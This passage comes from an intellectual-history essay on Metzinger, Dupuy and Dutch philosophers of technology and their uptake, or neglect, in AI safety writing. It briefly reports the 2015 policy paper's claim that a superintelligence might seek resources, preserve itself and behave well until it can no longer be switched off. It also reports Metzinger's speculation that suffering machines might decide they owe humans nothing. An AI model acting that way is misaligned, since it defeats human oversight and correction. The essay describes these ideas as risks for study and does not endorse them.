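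Calling the risk "incalculable" is also a problem, because it is hard to show that a risk nobody can estimate justifies giving up research that might be valuable. Metzinger's *Applied ethics* (2025), a short article in *Frontiers in Science*, offers a better argument, which he takes from the American philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. They hold that decision-makers should take a risk into account once its probability passes some low threshold. They put the threshold far below 0.1%, and the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 far above it. This argument requires only a rough lower bound on the probability. But it supports caution in general, and a 29-year ban would need further argument.

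*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for the moratorium is unsound because it makes a category error. The paper says he believes conscious artefacts would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. This overstates his view, since he says only that they might cause an explosion of suffering, and he thinks machine suffering could be so alien that humans would fail to notice it.

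Metzinger also connects suffering with the more familiar fear of losing control of AI. Machines that suffer might learn to recognise suffering in others, come to see it as a shared problem, and start imposing moral duties on themselves. They might then demand respect as moral agents and, if humans refused, conclude that they owed humans nothing. He offers this as speculation, but if he is right, even a researcher who cared only about human survival would have a reason to avoid creating machines that suffer.

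### A benevolent machine that wants no more humans

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagined an AI catastrophe in which alignment has worked. In most stories about AI catastrophe, a machine destroys humanity because its goals differ from ours. Metzinger's superintelligence respects human interests, knows more science than any human and reasons better about ethics, and people accept it as an authority on both subjects.

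The machine begins with the human wish to maximise happiness. It then finds that conscious animals suffer far more than they notice, because evolution has equipped them to deceive themselves. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, which people already half-recognise when they feel it is more important to help someone in pain than to cheer up someone who is content. It concludes that human values, once made consistent, give priority to minimising suffering. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it judges that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it decides to act benevolently. Humans can't accept this conclusion because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a drive to go on living even when it is against their interests.

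Metzinger doesn't say what the machine does next. Anti-natalism is the view that bringing people into existence is wrong, and its supporters generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. Metzinger still expects that humans would declare war on the machine. He stresses that the scenario is not a prediction and that its premise about the balance of suffering may be false. New drugs, meditation or neurotechnology might also make it false. He claims only that the scenario is free of contradiction, so a superior and altruistic moral reasoner could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism. He also published the scenario in German.

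Lukas Gloor, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, wrote the most detailed reply, *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*. He argued that the scenario leaves out the most important step, how the machine's designers told it to do ethics. A machine that inferred human values from people's choices would never classify the wish to live as a bias. One that worked out what people would want if they were better informed might, but there are many ways to do this and they could give different answers, so the designers would have settled much of the question before the machine began. Gloor also objected that the scenario covers only how lives feel and leaves out people's goals. But he found "existence bias" a useful concept and agreed that reducing suffering may matter more than creating happiness.

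Gloor's objection is a good one, and it is also evidence that a German philosopher's argument was taken up in the AI risk debate. Gloor found the argument's weak point and used it to think about how designers should specify an AI's values. But he and Metzinger already knew each other, having written a policy paper together two years earlier.

### The 2015 policy paper and what followed

The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, a German-speaking organisation known in English as the Effective Altruism Foundation, published the paper on 12 November 2015. Four of its six authors held posts at the foundation, one was a physicist in Basel and the other was Metzinger. The paper lists only his chair at Mainz, but the Sentience Institute describes him as a co-founder of the foundation.

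Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, gave German readers the standard case for worrying about advanced AI, with Bostrom as a main source. They explained that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal but would probably seek resources and try to preserve itself regardless, and that it might behave well until its makers could no longer switch it off. They adopted four design principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky: people should be able to understand an AI's workings, predict its actions, trust it to resist manipulation, and know who is responsible when it fails. They also directed readers to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In the chapter on artificial consciousness, they used Metzinger's four conditions for suffering.

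By the strict test of co-authorship, Metzinger was in contact with people working on AI risk, and his ideas shaped part of the 2015 paper. It is less clear how much he contributed to the other chapters. In the Sentience Institute interview, he vaguely recalled an argument that intelligent machines would fight for scarce resources and asked the host who had made it. The paper contains a version of that argument, so a colleague may have drafted the passage, or Metzinger may have forgotten it.

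The paper's recommendations are also milder than Metzinger's own. Mannino and colleagues rejected a ban on all risky AI research because the work would move to countries with lower standards. They said that people should avoid or delay creating artificial beings that can suffer, but for research on brain-like computers they asked for supervision by ethics committees, like those that oversee animal experiments, rather than a moratorium. Metzinger had already been arguing for a moratorium for years. He could consistently reject a ban on all risky research and support a narrower one, but research could also move abroad to escape his moratorium, which is presumably why he wants it to be global.

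An English summary, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed in December, and the foundation now marks it as out of date. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, which he developed from a 2017 lecture at the European Parliament, Metzinger proposes a set of worldwide rules and ends by quoting two of the paper's principles. One is that expensive precautions can be worthwhile even against unlikely disasters, if enough is at stake. The other is that people should not be too confident of their opinions where experts disagree.

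Metzinger's reading overlaps with effective altruists' in other ways. He cites Bostrom on superintelligence, the utilitarian Peter Singer on why all suffering counts, and Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering. Vinding also warned him privately that a good theory of suffering could help malicious people cause more of it.

Metzinger is a critical member of the effective altruism movement. He told the Sentience Institute that he gives away 10% of his gross income and that the first effective altruists he met impressed him with their wish to live ethically. But he sometimes feels that longtermism, the part of the movement most concerned with the distant future, is "a new branch of the entertainment industry". He complained that its members are drawn to thrilling topics such as space colonisation, that most of its writers publish on blogs instead of in peer-reviewed journals,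 and that it includes almost no women.

By 2025 Metzinger was citing a different group. His article relies on Sebo and Long, on a longer report by Long, Sebo and colleagues about taking AI welfare seriously, and on a paper by Moret about how people might harm AI systems. Moret argues that advanced systems will plausibly have interests of their own under all three major theories of well-being. The reference list includes neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. These citations show that Metzinger reads the new literature on AI welfare, but evidence of uptake would require Sebo, Long or Moret to use his work.

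Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism from outside the movement, lists both the thought experiment and Günther Anders's 1962 theses on the atomic age among the references of *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). This shows that someone writing about superintelligence can find a use for both a German analytic philosopher and a classic critic of technology, though it isn't evidence that AI safety writers have done so.

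### Long-term risks in the EU guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts to advise it on AI strategy and write ethics guidelines. Metzinger was one of its 52 members, who came from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. The group consulted the public on a draft between December 2018 and February 2019 and released the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

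Metzinger wanted the documents to discuss three long-term risks: an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control, an explosion of artificial suffering, and machines that become moral agents. He says the group deliberately removed all three after a short discussion, mainly because industry lobbyists thought mentioning them would spoil the marketing. He adds that such risks often strike people as "unrealistic", a word he attributes to a note in the published guidelines.

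Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician at Chalmers University who later wrote *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), helped Metzinger. The day after the guidelines appeared, Häggström wrote on his blog that he had commented on the draft in January and then worked with Metzinger on some text for the guidelines, none of which survived. He didn't say what the text was about, but it probably dealt at least partly with long-term risks, because he endorsed Metzinger's complaint that the group had destroyed the substance of the guidelines on that subject.

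Metzinger made the complaint in a newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject. He said that "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy.

His accounts differ about who was to blame. In 2021 he emphasised the lobbyists, but in the Sentience Institute interview he also described professors of AI who threatened not to sign if the document mentioned superintelligence. He said everybody dismissed the subject as science fiction, which can't be literally true, because Jaan Tallinn was also in the group. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the 2015 policy paper names him among the leading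 advocates of AI safety.

The published accounts don't show that Tallinn took part in the drafting with Metzinger and Häggström. CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published* mentions his membership of the expert group and says that CSER researchers Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield advised it. Avin and Belfield, in *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, describe their contribution as a submission to the group. Häggström mentions only Metzinger. The three may have worked separately towards the same end, or Tallinn may have helped in ways nobody recorded.

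The episode fits poorly with the idea that AI safety researchers and European thinkers never meet. A philosopher from Mainz, a mathematician from Gothenburg and two researchers from Cambridge all tried to influence the same document, and at least two of them wanted it to take long-term risks seriously. According to Metzinger's account, their opponents were lobbyists and computer scientists, and none of their objections had to do with continental philosophy.

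### Tradition, ties or money

Metzinger's career shows that AI safety is not cut off from all European philosophy. It also counts against location as a complete explanation of the isolation, because effective altruists used his ideas even though he worked in Germany. His case is consistent with the explanation based on the analytic–continental split.

Two rival explanations, personal ties and funding, also fit Metzinger's case. He had ties to a group of German-speaking effective altruists that included Gloor, who wrote the fullest reply to his thought experiment. Funding could have had the same effect even if none of it went to Metzinger, who already had a professor's salary, because an organisation that could afford to employ researchers on AI risk was in a position to write a paper with him. Publishing in English must have helped too, but many philosophers whom AI safety writers don't read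 also publish in English.

Metzinger's ethics may explain his place in the AI risk debate as much as his training does. He puts reducing suffering first, worries about animals and accepts that small probabilities of enormous harm deserve attention. Many effective altruists hold similar views, but many analytic philosophers don't, and one such as Bernard Williams would have been a much less likely co-author.

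Comparisons with other philosophers could separate these explanations. The table gives what each would predict if it were the main cause.

| Evidence | Tradition | Personal ties | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Metzinger's work before he knew the foundation's staff | Substantial | Little | Little |
| Use of similar German analytic philosophers with no link to effective altruism | Similar to his | Much less | Much less |
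| Use of a German phenomenologist who is friends with the foundation's staff | Little | Similar to his | Depends on whether their projects have money |
| Use of his work after the foundation's money runs out | Unchanged | Continues among friends | Falls sharply |

Personal ties explain the evidence so far slightly better than tradition alone does, since the policy paper came before Gloor's reply. But the Sentience Institute interview suggests that relevant work could attract attention without an introduction. The host showed no sign of knowing Metzinger, and apparently invited him because he had written about artificial sentience, which the institute studies. However, the interview came seven years after the policy paper, when he already had a reputation among effective altruists.

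Even if personal ties were the main reason for Metzinger's involvement, their origin would still matter. Adriano Mannino, the policy paper's first author, is a philosopher, and he may have approached Metzinger after reading him as a student of analytic philosophy. In that case, the analytic tradition would explain much of Metzinger's involvement, because it led to the tie. But the two could also have met through animal ethics or the secular humanist movement. Metzinger sits on the advisory board of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, a German humanist organisation, and a friendship that began there would have little to do with analytic philosophy.

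The most useful evidence probably dates from before 2015. By his own account, Metzinger had argued against artificial suffering in print since 2009, when he published *The Ego Tunnel*, a popular book in English. If AI safety writers who had never met him were already discussing the argument before 2015, his tradition or the quality of his work must have been enough to reach them. If they took it up only after he began working with the foundation, the introduction was probably the reason.

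## Jean-Pierre Dupuy: a French theorist of catastrophe at Stanford

Jean-Pierre Dupuy is a French philosopher who writes about catastrophes and the theory of rational choice. He has taught at Stanford since 1987, yet AI safety writers have made hardly any use of his work. Metzinger lived in Germany but had friends in effective altruism, whereas Dupuy spent part of every year in the San Francisco Bay Area, near the rationalist community. Several of the usual obstacles were absent in his case, since he had mathematical training and published in English on a puzzle that mattered a great deal to AI safety researchers. The investor Peter Thiel gave money both to an organisation whose research Dupuy directed and to one that employed Yudkowsky.

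### Enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy set out his theory of catastrophe in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which he translates as "enlightened doomsaying". In his Stanford profile, he presents the theory as a third position between fatalism and complacency. The disasters he lists there include nuclear war, climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, financial meltdown and runaway technologies such as synthetic biology. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention AI.

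Dupuy thinks people who fail to prevent a disaster often know enough about it but don't believe what they know. As long as the disaster is only one of several possible futures, they can easily put it out of their minds, and further research adds to their knowledge without making them believe it. He therefore recommends that people treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, imagine looking back after it has happened, ask what they could have done to stop it, and then do that.

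This is too strong as a general claim about people. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen, and in the late 1990s companies spent heavily on repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000. But house fires have familiar precedents, and the software problem had a known date. Dupuy is more convincing about dangers without a precedent or a date.

His recommendation also leads to a paradox. The prophet Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall within forty days, but its people repented and the city survived, so his prediction was false because they heeded it. Modern forecasters can face the same problem. Suppose a government will act only if a forecast puts the risk of some disaster at 10% or more, and that acting would cut the risk to 1%, while inaction would leave it at 20%. Every forecast would then be wrong, because a forecast of 10% or more would lead the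 government to cut the risk to 1%, and a lower one would leave it at 20%.

Writers close to effective altruism have noticed this problem too. Unfolding Atlas' blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making more conditional predictions, such as "20% if the government does nothing". It also refers readers to an essay by Stefan Schubert on "sleepwalk bias", the mistake of forecasting as if people would walk into a disaster without reacting. A conditional prediction can be accurate however people respond, but it wouldn't satisfy Dupuy, because it turns the disaster back into a mere possibility. Schubert also thinks forecasters underestimate how much people will react, whereas Dupuy thinks people react too little.

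Dupuy looks instead for a future that stays true after people have heard about it and responded. Mathematicians call this a fixpoint. The government with the 10% threshold has none, but one that responded gradually might. If the true risk were always half of one minus the forecast, the forecaster would need a number *p* that satisfies

p = ½(1 − p)

The solution is one third, because if she announced that risk, the government's response would leave a risk of one third. To apply this idea to human choices, Dupuy needed an account of how a decision relates to other people's predictions of it.

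### Newcomb's problem and projected time

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle about decisions and predictions, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

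One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. By this calculation, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in place, so a player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would by taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains.

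In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but disagree about a counterfactual, that is, about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Two-boxers hold the prediction fixed. They think that if a player who took both boxes had taken only one, the predictor would have been wrong and she would have found nothing. One-boxers think the predictor would have foreseen that choice too. Neither side thinks a choice can cause a past event. One-boxers think only that a different choice would have meant a different prediction, and this kind of dependence, unlike causation, can run in either direction through time.

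Dupuy named the two-boxer's picture of time "occurring time" and the one-boxer's "projected time". In occurring time, the past is fixed and the future branches. In projected time, the future is fixed, and people anticipate it and react in ways that help bring it about. The future and the past therefore form a loop, and a rational agent looks for a future that will still come about when people anticipate it and react to it.

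Dupuy connects this with a much older puzzle from the Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus, who argued that three plausible principles can't all be true: the past is fixed, the impossible never follows from the possible, and the future is open. Dupuy says he has spent about 15 years on a new solution. Projected time departs from the first principle in a limited sense. Nobody can cause the past to change, but the past would have been different if someone had later chosen differently.

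### The assurance game

The assurance game applies the same idea to two people. Peter moves first and can either stop or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she chooses between cooperating and cheating.

| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cheats | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last move. If Mary gets a turn, she can have 2 by cheating or 1 by cooperating, so she will cheat. Peter foresees that he would lose 1 by trusting her, so he stops. Both get nothing, although both would have preferred 1 each.

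Fourny and colleagues start at the first move and discard every outcome that the players couldn't both predict and reach:

1. Suppose everyone knows that Peter will trust Mary and she will cheat. Peter would then stop, because 0 is better than −1, and Mary would never get a turn. The prediction would prevent itself from coming true, so (−1,2) can't be the outcome.
2. Peter now has to choose between 0 if he stops and 1 if he trusts Mary. He trusts her.
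3. Cheating is no longer possible, so Mary cooperates and each player gets 1.

If both players foresee (1,1), neither has a reason to depart from it. Peter has no reason to stop. Mary has no reason to cheat, because she thinks that if she were going to, Peter would have known and never trusted her. The researchers compare the discarded outcome to a time traveller who kills his grandfather and so prevents his own journey.

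They call the outcome that survives this process the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. They prove that exactly one exists in every finite game without chance events in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome would be better for both players, though one player can still do worse than under backward induction. In another of their games, a referee adds a dollar to a pot each time a player declines to take it. Under backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. Under the new method, with a limit of five dollars, both players wait until the end and the first player gets five.

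The method also avoids a problem with backward induction, which assumes that players would be rational at the last move and then concludes that rational players would never reach it. Game theorists such as Robert Aumann and Robert Stalnaker have argued for decades about whether this is coherent. Fourny and colleagues don't need to settle the argument, because they assume rationality only for moves the players actually make.

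Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, adapts the game in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2018), making Peter a baker who hands Mary a loaf before she pays. Many customers pay even when nobody could force them to, and Fourny counts this in the theory's favour. This is weak evidence, because a customer who would feel guilty about stealing doesn't prefer free bread. Her payoffs therefore differ from Mary's, and ordinary game theory also predicts that she will pay.

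A more serious objection is that when Mary decides whether to pay, she already has the loaf and can see that Peter has trusted her. Fourny replies that she rules out cheating because it belongs to a sequence of events that couldn't have happened. But she could physically walk out of the shop without paying. If she did, it would follow from the theory that Peter wasn't a perfect predictor or that Mary wasn't the kind of reasoner it describes.

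The theory is easier to defend as advice about what kind of person to be. Suppose Peter predicts Mary's behaviour correctly with probability *q* and trusts her only if he expects her to pay. If the payoffs are sums of money, an honest Mary can expect *q* and a dishonest one 2(1 − *q*). Honesty therefore earns her more on average whenever Peter is right more than two thirds of the time, so his predictions can be far from perfect.

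The assurance game also reveals a difficulty for enlightened doomsaying. Mary's cheating can't be part of the fixed future, because Peter would prevent it if he foresaw it. The same is true of any catastrophe that people would prevent if they foresaw it. But once people decide that the catastrophe is impossible, they lose their reason for preventing it.

Dupuy's solution is to keep the catastrophe in the future as an accident with a very small weight, ε. His main example is nuclear deterrence. If ε were zero, leaders would have nothing to fear and deterrence would fail. If it is slightly greater than zero, nuclear war remains part of the future they anticipate, and fear makes them avoid it. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy begins with the German name of Heisenberg's principle, which can mean either uncertainty or indeterminacy. Uncertainty is a gap in what someone knows about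 a system, whereas indeterminacy would belong to the system itself. Dupuy thinks ε is an indeterminacy, so that the future contains both the accident and its absence.

An ordinary game theorist could explain deterrence without this theory of time, because a threat is frightening as long as it has some chance of leading to war. Dupuy adds the attitude of regarding the catastrophe as a destiny that people keep postponing. Psychologists would have to determine whether this attitude makes people more careful than an honest estimate of the risk would.

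### Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010) worked on the same puzzle in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He wanted a theory under which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to choose alike and should therefore cooperate, which he called superrationality. Yudkowsky shows how his theory formalises this idea, and Fourny and colleagues describe their own version of rationality as the equivalent of superrationality for games in which players take turns.

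Dupuy and Yudkowsky also make some very similar remarks about time. Yudkowsky wants decision theorists to stop talking about changing the future and to say that a decision determines it. He writes that "the future is already written, and we are ourselves the writers". Dupuy could have used this sentence to explain projected time.

Fourny and colleagues assume from the start that a decision and its prediction are linked, while Yudkowsky derives the link from computation. Two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum without either influencing the other, because both carry out the same calculation. Similarly, a good predictor works through something like the player's own reasoning, so when she decides, she settles the result of that reasoning wherever it takes place. Yudkowsky's theory also differs in being a guide for a single agent, while the French theory finds the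 outcome of a game between several.

This difference matters in a case that Yudkowsky discusses at length. Suppose 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of those who don't. Researchers then discover a gene that causes both abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk for both groups, even though it is evidence of having the gene. Yudkowsky's theory recommends chewing, because a person's reasoning doesn't affect her genes or predict them the way it predicts a copy of itself.

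Evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen, seems to imply that they shouldn't chew the gum. In *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy (1994) defended the rationality of evidential reasoning, and his examples included a very similar case, the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that smoking and cancer might have a common cause. Yudkowsky would probably have disagreed with Dupuy. But he cites other philosophers he disagrees with, including defenders of evidential decision theory such as Richard Jeffrey, so disagreement can't explain why he left Dupuy out.

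None of the 43 entries in Yudkowsky's bibliography is by Dupuy. Yudkowsky couldn't have cited Dupuy's joint paper with Fourny and Reiche, which came later, but Dupuy had published a chapter on Newcomb's problem in 1992 and an article on projected time in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading analytic journal, in 2000. Besides work by famous analytic philosophers, the bibliography includes a blog post, a mailing-list message, the film *The Matrix*, an article in French by the economist Maurice Allais and a doctoral thesis on Newcomb's problem by Marion Ledwig at the University of Constance in Germany.

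The omission is only weak evidence of neglect, because the literature on Newcomb's problem is huge and 43 entries can't cover much of it. Dupuy's article was also easy to miss. Its title referred to a new concept of equilibrium in the social sciences and didn't mention Newcomb, and his chapter appeared in a volume on economics and cognitive science.

### Dupuy's position at Stanford

Dupuy's training looks like that of an analytic philosopher. He studied at the École Polytechnique and the École des Mines in Paris, two of France's leading engineering schools, and describes himself as a philosopher with a background in mathematics and logic. According to his Stanford University staff profile, he founded the École Polytechnique's philosophical research group in 1982 and is a researcher at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. One of his books traces cognitive science and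 AI back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and animals.

Other parts of his career point towards continental philosophy. He is a professor of French, worked with the social critic Ivan Illich, and has taught courses on the problem of evil and on "apocalyptic thinking". Metanexus' short biography *Dupuy, Jean-Pierre* lists the relationship of critical theory to logical and scientific thinking among his interests.

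It makes more sense to classify Dupuy's two bodies of work separately. The papers on games and Newcomb's problem are analytic, since they define their terms, prove theorems and answer objections. Enlightened doomsaying uses the same theory of time but draws on Jonas and Anders, and is closer to continental philosophy. If the analytic–continental split explains the isolation, AI safety writers should have used the first body of work and ignored the second. If location explains it, they should have used both, though this prediction is weaker because Dupuy taught at Stanford for only one quarter of each year and was otherwise based in Paris.

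### Thiel's money

Dupuy's link to Thiel came through René Girard, a French literary scholar who also taught at Stanford. Girard argued that people learn what to want by imitating each other, that this makes them rivals for the same things, and that communities have traditionally escaped the resulting violence by uniting against a scapegoat. Dupuy had published a book on Girard by 1978. Thiel met Girard as a Stanford student in the late 1980s and, as he told Worldcrunch, got to know him very well over the next 20 years.

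Imitatio, an organisation that promotes Girard's theory, began in 2008 after conversations between Thiel, Girard and Robert Hamerton-Kelly. Worldcrunch names Thiel as its founder. Dupuy was its director of research by June of that year, according to a Stanford News Service article reprinted in *René Girard @100* (2023) on the literary blog The Book Haven. About 40 scholars had attended its first conference at Stanford in April. Imitatio has since supported new editions of Girard's writings, research on economics by André Orléan and work with archaeologists. Thiel and Dupuy both spoke at Girard's memorial at Stanford.

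Thiel was already supporting Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), before Imitatio existed. In 2006 Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* described him as the institute's adviser and patron. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* says that Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded this annual conference, which first took place at Stanford that year. The institute's director told Fight Aging! that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised the event. Dupuy's profile lists an affiliation with the same programme but no start date.

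The gifts are documented unevenly:

- On 10 May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a matching challenge of $400,000 with Thiel's backing.
- By October 2009 he had given more than $100,000, according to Forbes (2009).
- In late 2010 he offered to match other people's gifts to eight organisations, including the institute, up to $1,000 per donor for each. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that about 200 potential donors were present.
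- In February 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel.
- MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, gives the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000.

Thiel therefore supplied between a third and a half of the institute's income at about the time it published Yudkowsky's paper. He was funding two groups that were thinking about prediction, free choice and the end of the world. Dupuy, the research director of one of them, had written about Newcomb's problem for nearly two decades. There is no sign that Thiel or anyone else introduced Dupuy to Yudkowsky.

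### Uptake on LessWrong and in books

Dupuy's game theory eventually reached LessWrong through Fourny. The forum has a primer on non-Nashian game theory, which drops John Nash's assumption that each player treats the others' strategies as fixed. Fourny almost certainly wrote it. A commenter who signs himself Ghislain answered a technical question about the primer as its author would. Elsewhere on the forum, he offered links to Fourny's papers as his own work to another member, whose post he said he had found through a search engine.

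The primer's readers took it seriously. One asked whether a player can "know" something that his own reaction would make false. Others compared the theory with decision theories from AI safety, or thought it might suit AI systems that can inspect one another. Another objected that the theory was all or nothing, because only someone with godlike knowledge could predict an opponent well enough. That seems to go too far, given the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game. These exchanges count as uptake, but they were about the mathematics rather than Dupuy's theory of catastrophe.

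AI safety researchers had also tried to solve a similar problem. About a decade ago, Kosoy's *Superrationality in arbitrary games* proposed an equilibrium that would extend Hofstadter's idea to all games, including those between agents that are transparent to one another. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extended the idea to games in which the players' positions differ. The two solutions are not the same, but researchers working on one would have had good reason to read the other, so irrelevance is a poor explanation for the neglect of Dupuy's formal work.

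Enlightened doomsaying seems to have had even less uptake. Neither Bostrom's *Superintelligence* nor Ord's *The Precipice*, two of the best-known books on existential risk, appears to discuss it. Bostrom and Ord were trying to get people to take a possible catastrophe seriously, so a theory about why people ignore catastrophes would have been an obvious subject. There may be scattered mentions elsewhere.

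### Which explanations suffer

The analytic–continental split explains why AI safety writers overlooked Dupuy's theory of catastrophe, but it mostly fails to explain why they overlooked his game theory. If they respond to explicit premises and proofs, they should have used the game theory, which has both and deals with one of their favourite puzzles. One case proves little, but analytic methods were clearly not enough to get Dupuy noticed.

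Dupuy's reputation as a continental theorist of catastrophe could also have put people off his game theory if they knew about both. But nothing suggests that Yudkowsky had heard of Dupuy in 2010, so the reputation could have affected him only indirectly, for example if colleagues who knew both fields didn't think of recommending Dupuy. On LessWrong, where Fourny presented the mathematics without the theory of catastrophe, readers objected to particular steps and not to where the ideas came from.

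Dupuy's case also weakens the simplest explanations based on location and funding. Working at Stanford didn't bring him to AI safety researchers' attention, though he was there for only part of the year, and neither did sharing a patron with them. Thiel funded Imitatio to promote Girard and the Singularity Institute to work on AI, but neither organization had to read the other's publications. If a donor had paid for a joint workshop, the result might have been different, so the case is evidence only against the idea that shared funding is enough to connect two groups.

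Language can't explain the neglect of the game theory, because Dupuy and Fourny published it in English. Language may have mattered more for enlightened doomsaying, since the English translation of the 2002 book came out about two decades later. Dupuy's post in a French department may have kept him away from philosophy students who went on to work on AI risk, but he also had formal links to political science and to Stanford's programmes on language and computation.

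Personal ties are the explanation that best fits this case. Dupuy's closest links to Thiel ran through the Girardians, a circle of literary scholars, theologians and social scientists with its own conferences and journal. Yudkowsky's colleagues met at the Singularity Summit and on LessWrong. Thiel belonged to both groups, which shows that one person could enjoy French theory and worry about superintelligence, but he doesn't seem to have brought them together.

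Differences in philosophical tradition may still have helped separate the groups. Dupuy was interested in Girard before he came to Stanford, and someone with purely analytic interests would have been less likely to join Girard's circle. But Girard doesn't represent continental philosophy well. He was a literary scholar who defended Christianity, and theologians were among his most committed followers. Religion could have separated his circle from the largely secular rationalists just as easily as philosophical method.

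A small comparison with Marion Ledwig's thesis favours the split explanation. She and Dupuy both wrote about Newcomb's problem and had bases in Europe, and neither has any known tie to Yudkowsky, yet Yudkowsky cited her and not Dupuy. Her work was more conventionally analytic, but it was also called *Newcomb's Problem*, so anyone searching for the puzzle by name could have found it. A fairer test would compare Dupuy's article with analytic papers from the same period that discussed Newcomb's problem under equally unhelpful titles. If AI safety writers missed most of those too, Dupuy's tradition would explain little about why they missed his article.

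## Analytic philosophers of technology in Europe

Dupuy is hard to classify because he combined analytic and continental interests. The philosophers of technology at the Dutch technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente are a clearer test case. Many of them have analytic training, publish in English, and study how to keep machines under control and build values into them. If the analytic–continental split explains AI safety's isolation, we would expect AI safety writers to have used these philosophers' work.

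### The turn to engineering

The Twente philosopher Brey (1996) found hardly any general philosophy of technology in the Anglo-American analytic tradition. Most of the field descended from phenomenology and critical theory. *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* (Brey, 2010) describes how the field had changed. Younger philosophers complained that authors such as Heidegger and Ellul were too gloomy, treated technology as an unstoppable force, and wrote about "Technology-with-a-capital-T" without looking closely at any particular machine.

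Some of these younger philosophers, including Andrew Feenberg and Don Ihde, kept the old questions about society but studied concrete technologies. Peter Kroes at Delft, Anthonie Meijers at Eindhoven and the American Joseph Pitt broke more sharply with the past. They thought the philosophy of technology had never really been about technology, and wanted philosophers to describe what engineers do and make before judging the social consequences. Kroes and Meijers edited one of the movement's main texts, *The Empirical Turn in the Philosophy of Technology* (2000).

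Maarten Franssen's work at Delft is a good example of the style. An engineer choosing between designs for a car has to weigh safety, price and fuel use, and the designs rank differently on each criterion, much as candidates rank differently with each voter. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. Franssen argued that the same result applies to design criteria, so engineers often can't show that a design is the best overall. Gabriel faced a similar obstacle when he asked how an AI should combine people's conflicting moral views.

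Not everyone in the Dutch group is analytic. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who made his name at Twente, builds on Ihde's phenomenology to study how devices change what people perceive and do. Even for the others, the label "analytic" is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it means little more than a shared educational background. That is enough to test the split explanation, which is largely about what people learned to read as students.

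### Structure, function and value

Kroes and Meijers are best known for the view that technical artefacts have a dual nature, which means that a full description of an artefact has to cover both its physical structure and its intended function. A physicist could describe the shape and hardness of a knife completely without mentioning what it is for. But a purpose alone is not enough to make an artefact, since a perpetual motion machine has a clear purpose and nobody can build one.

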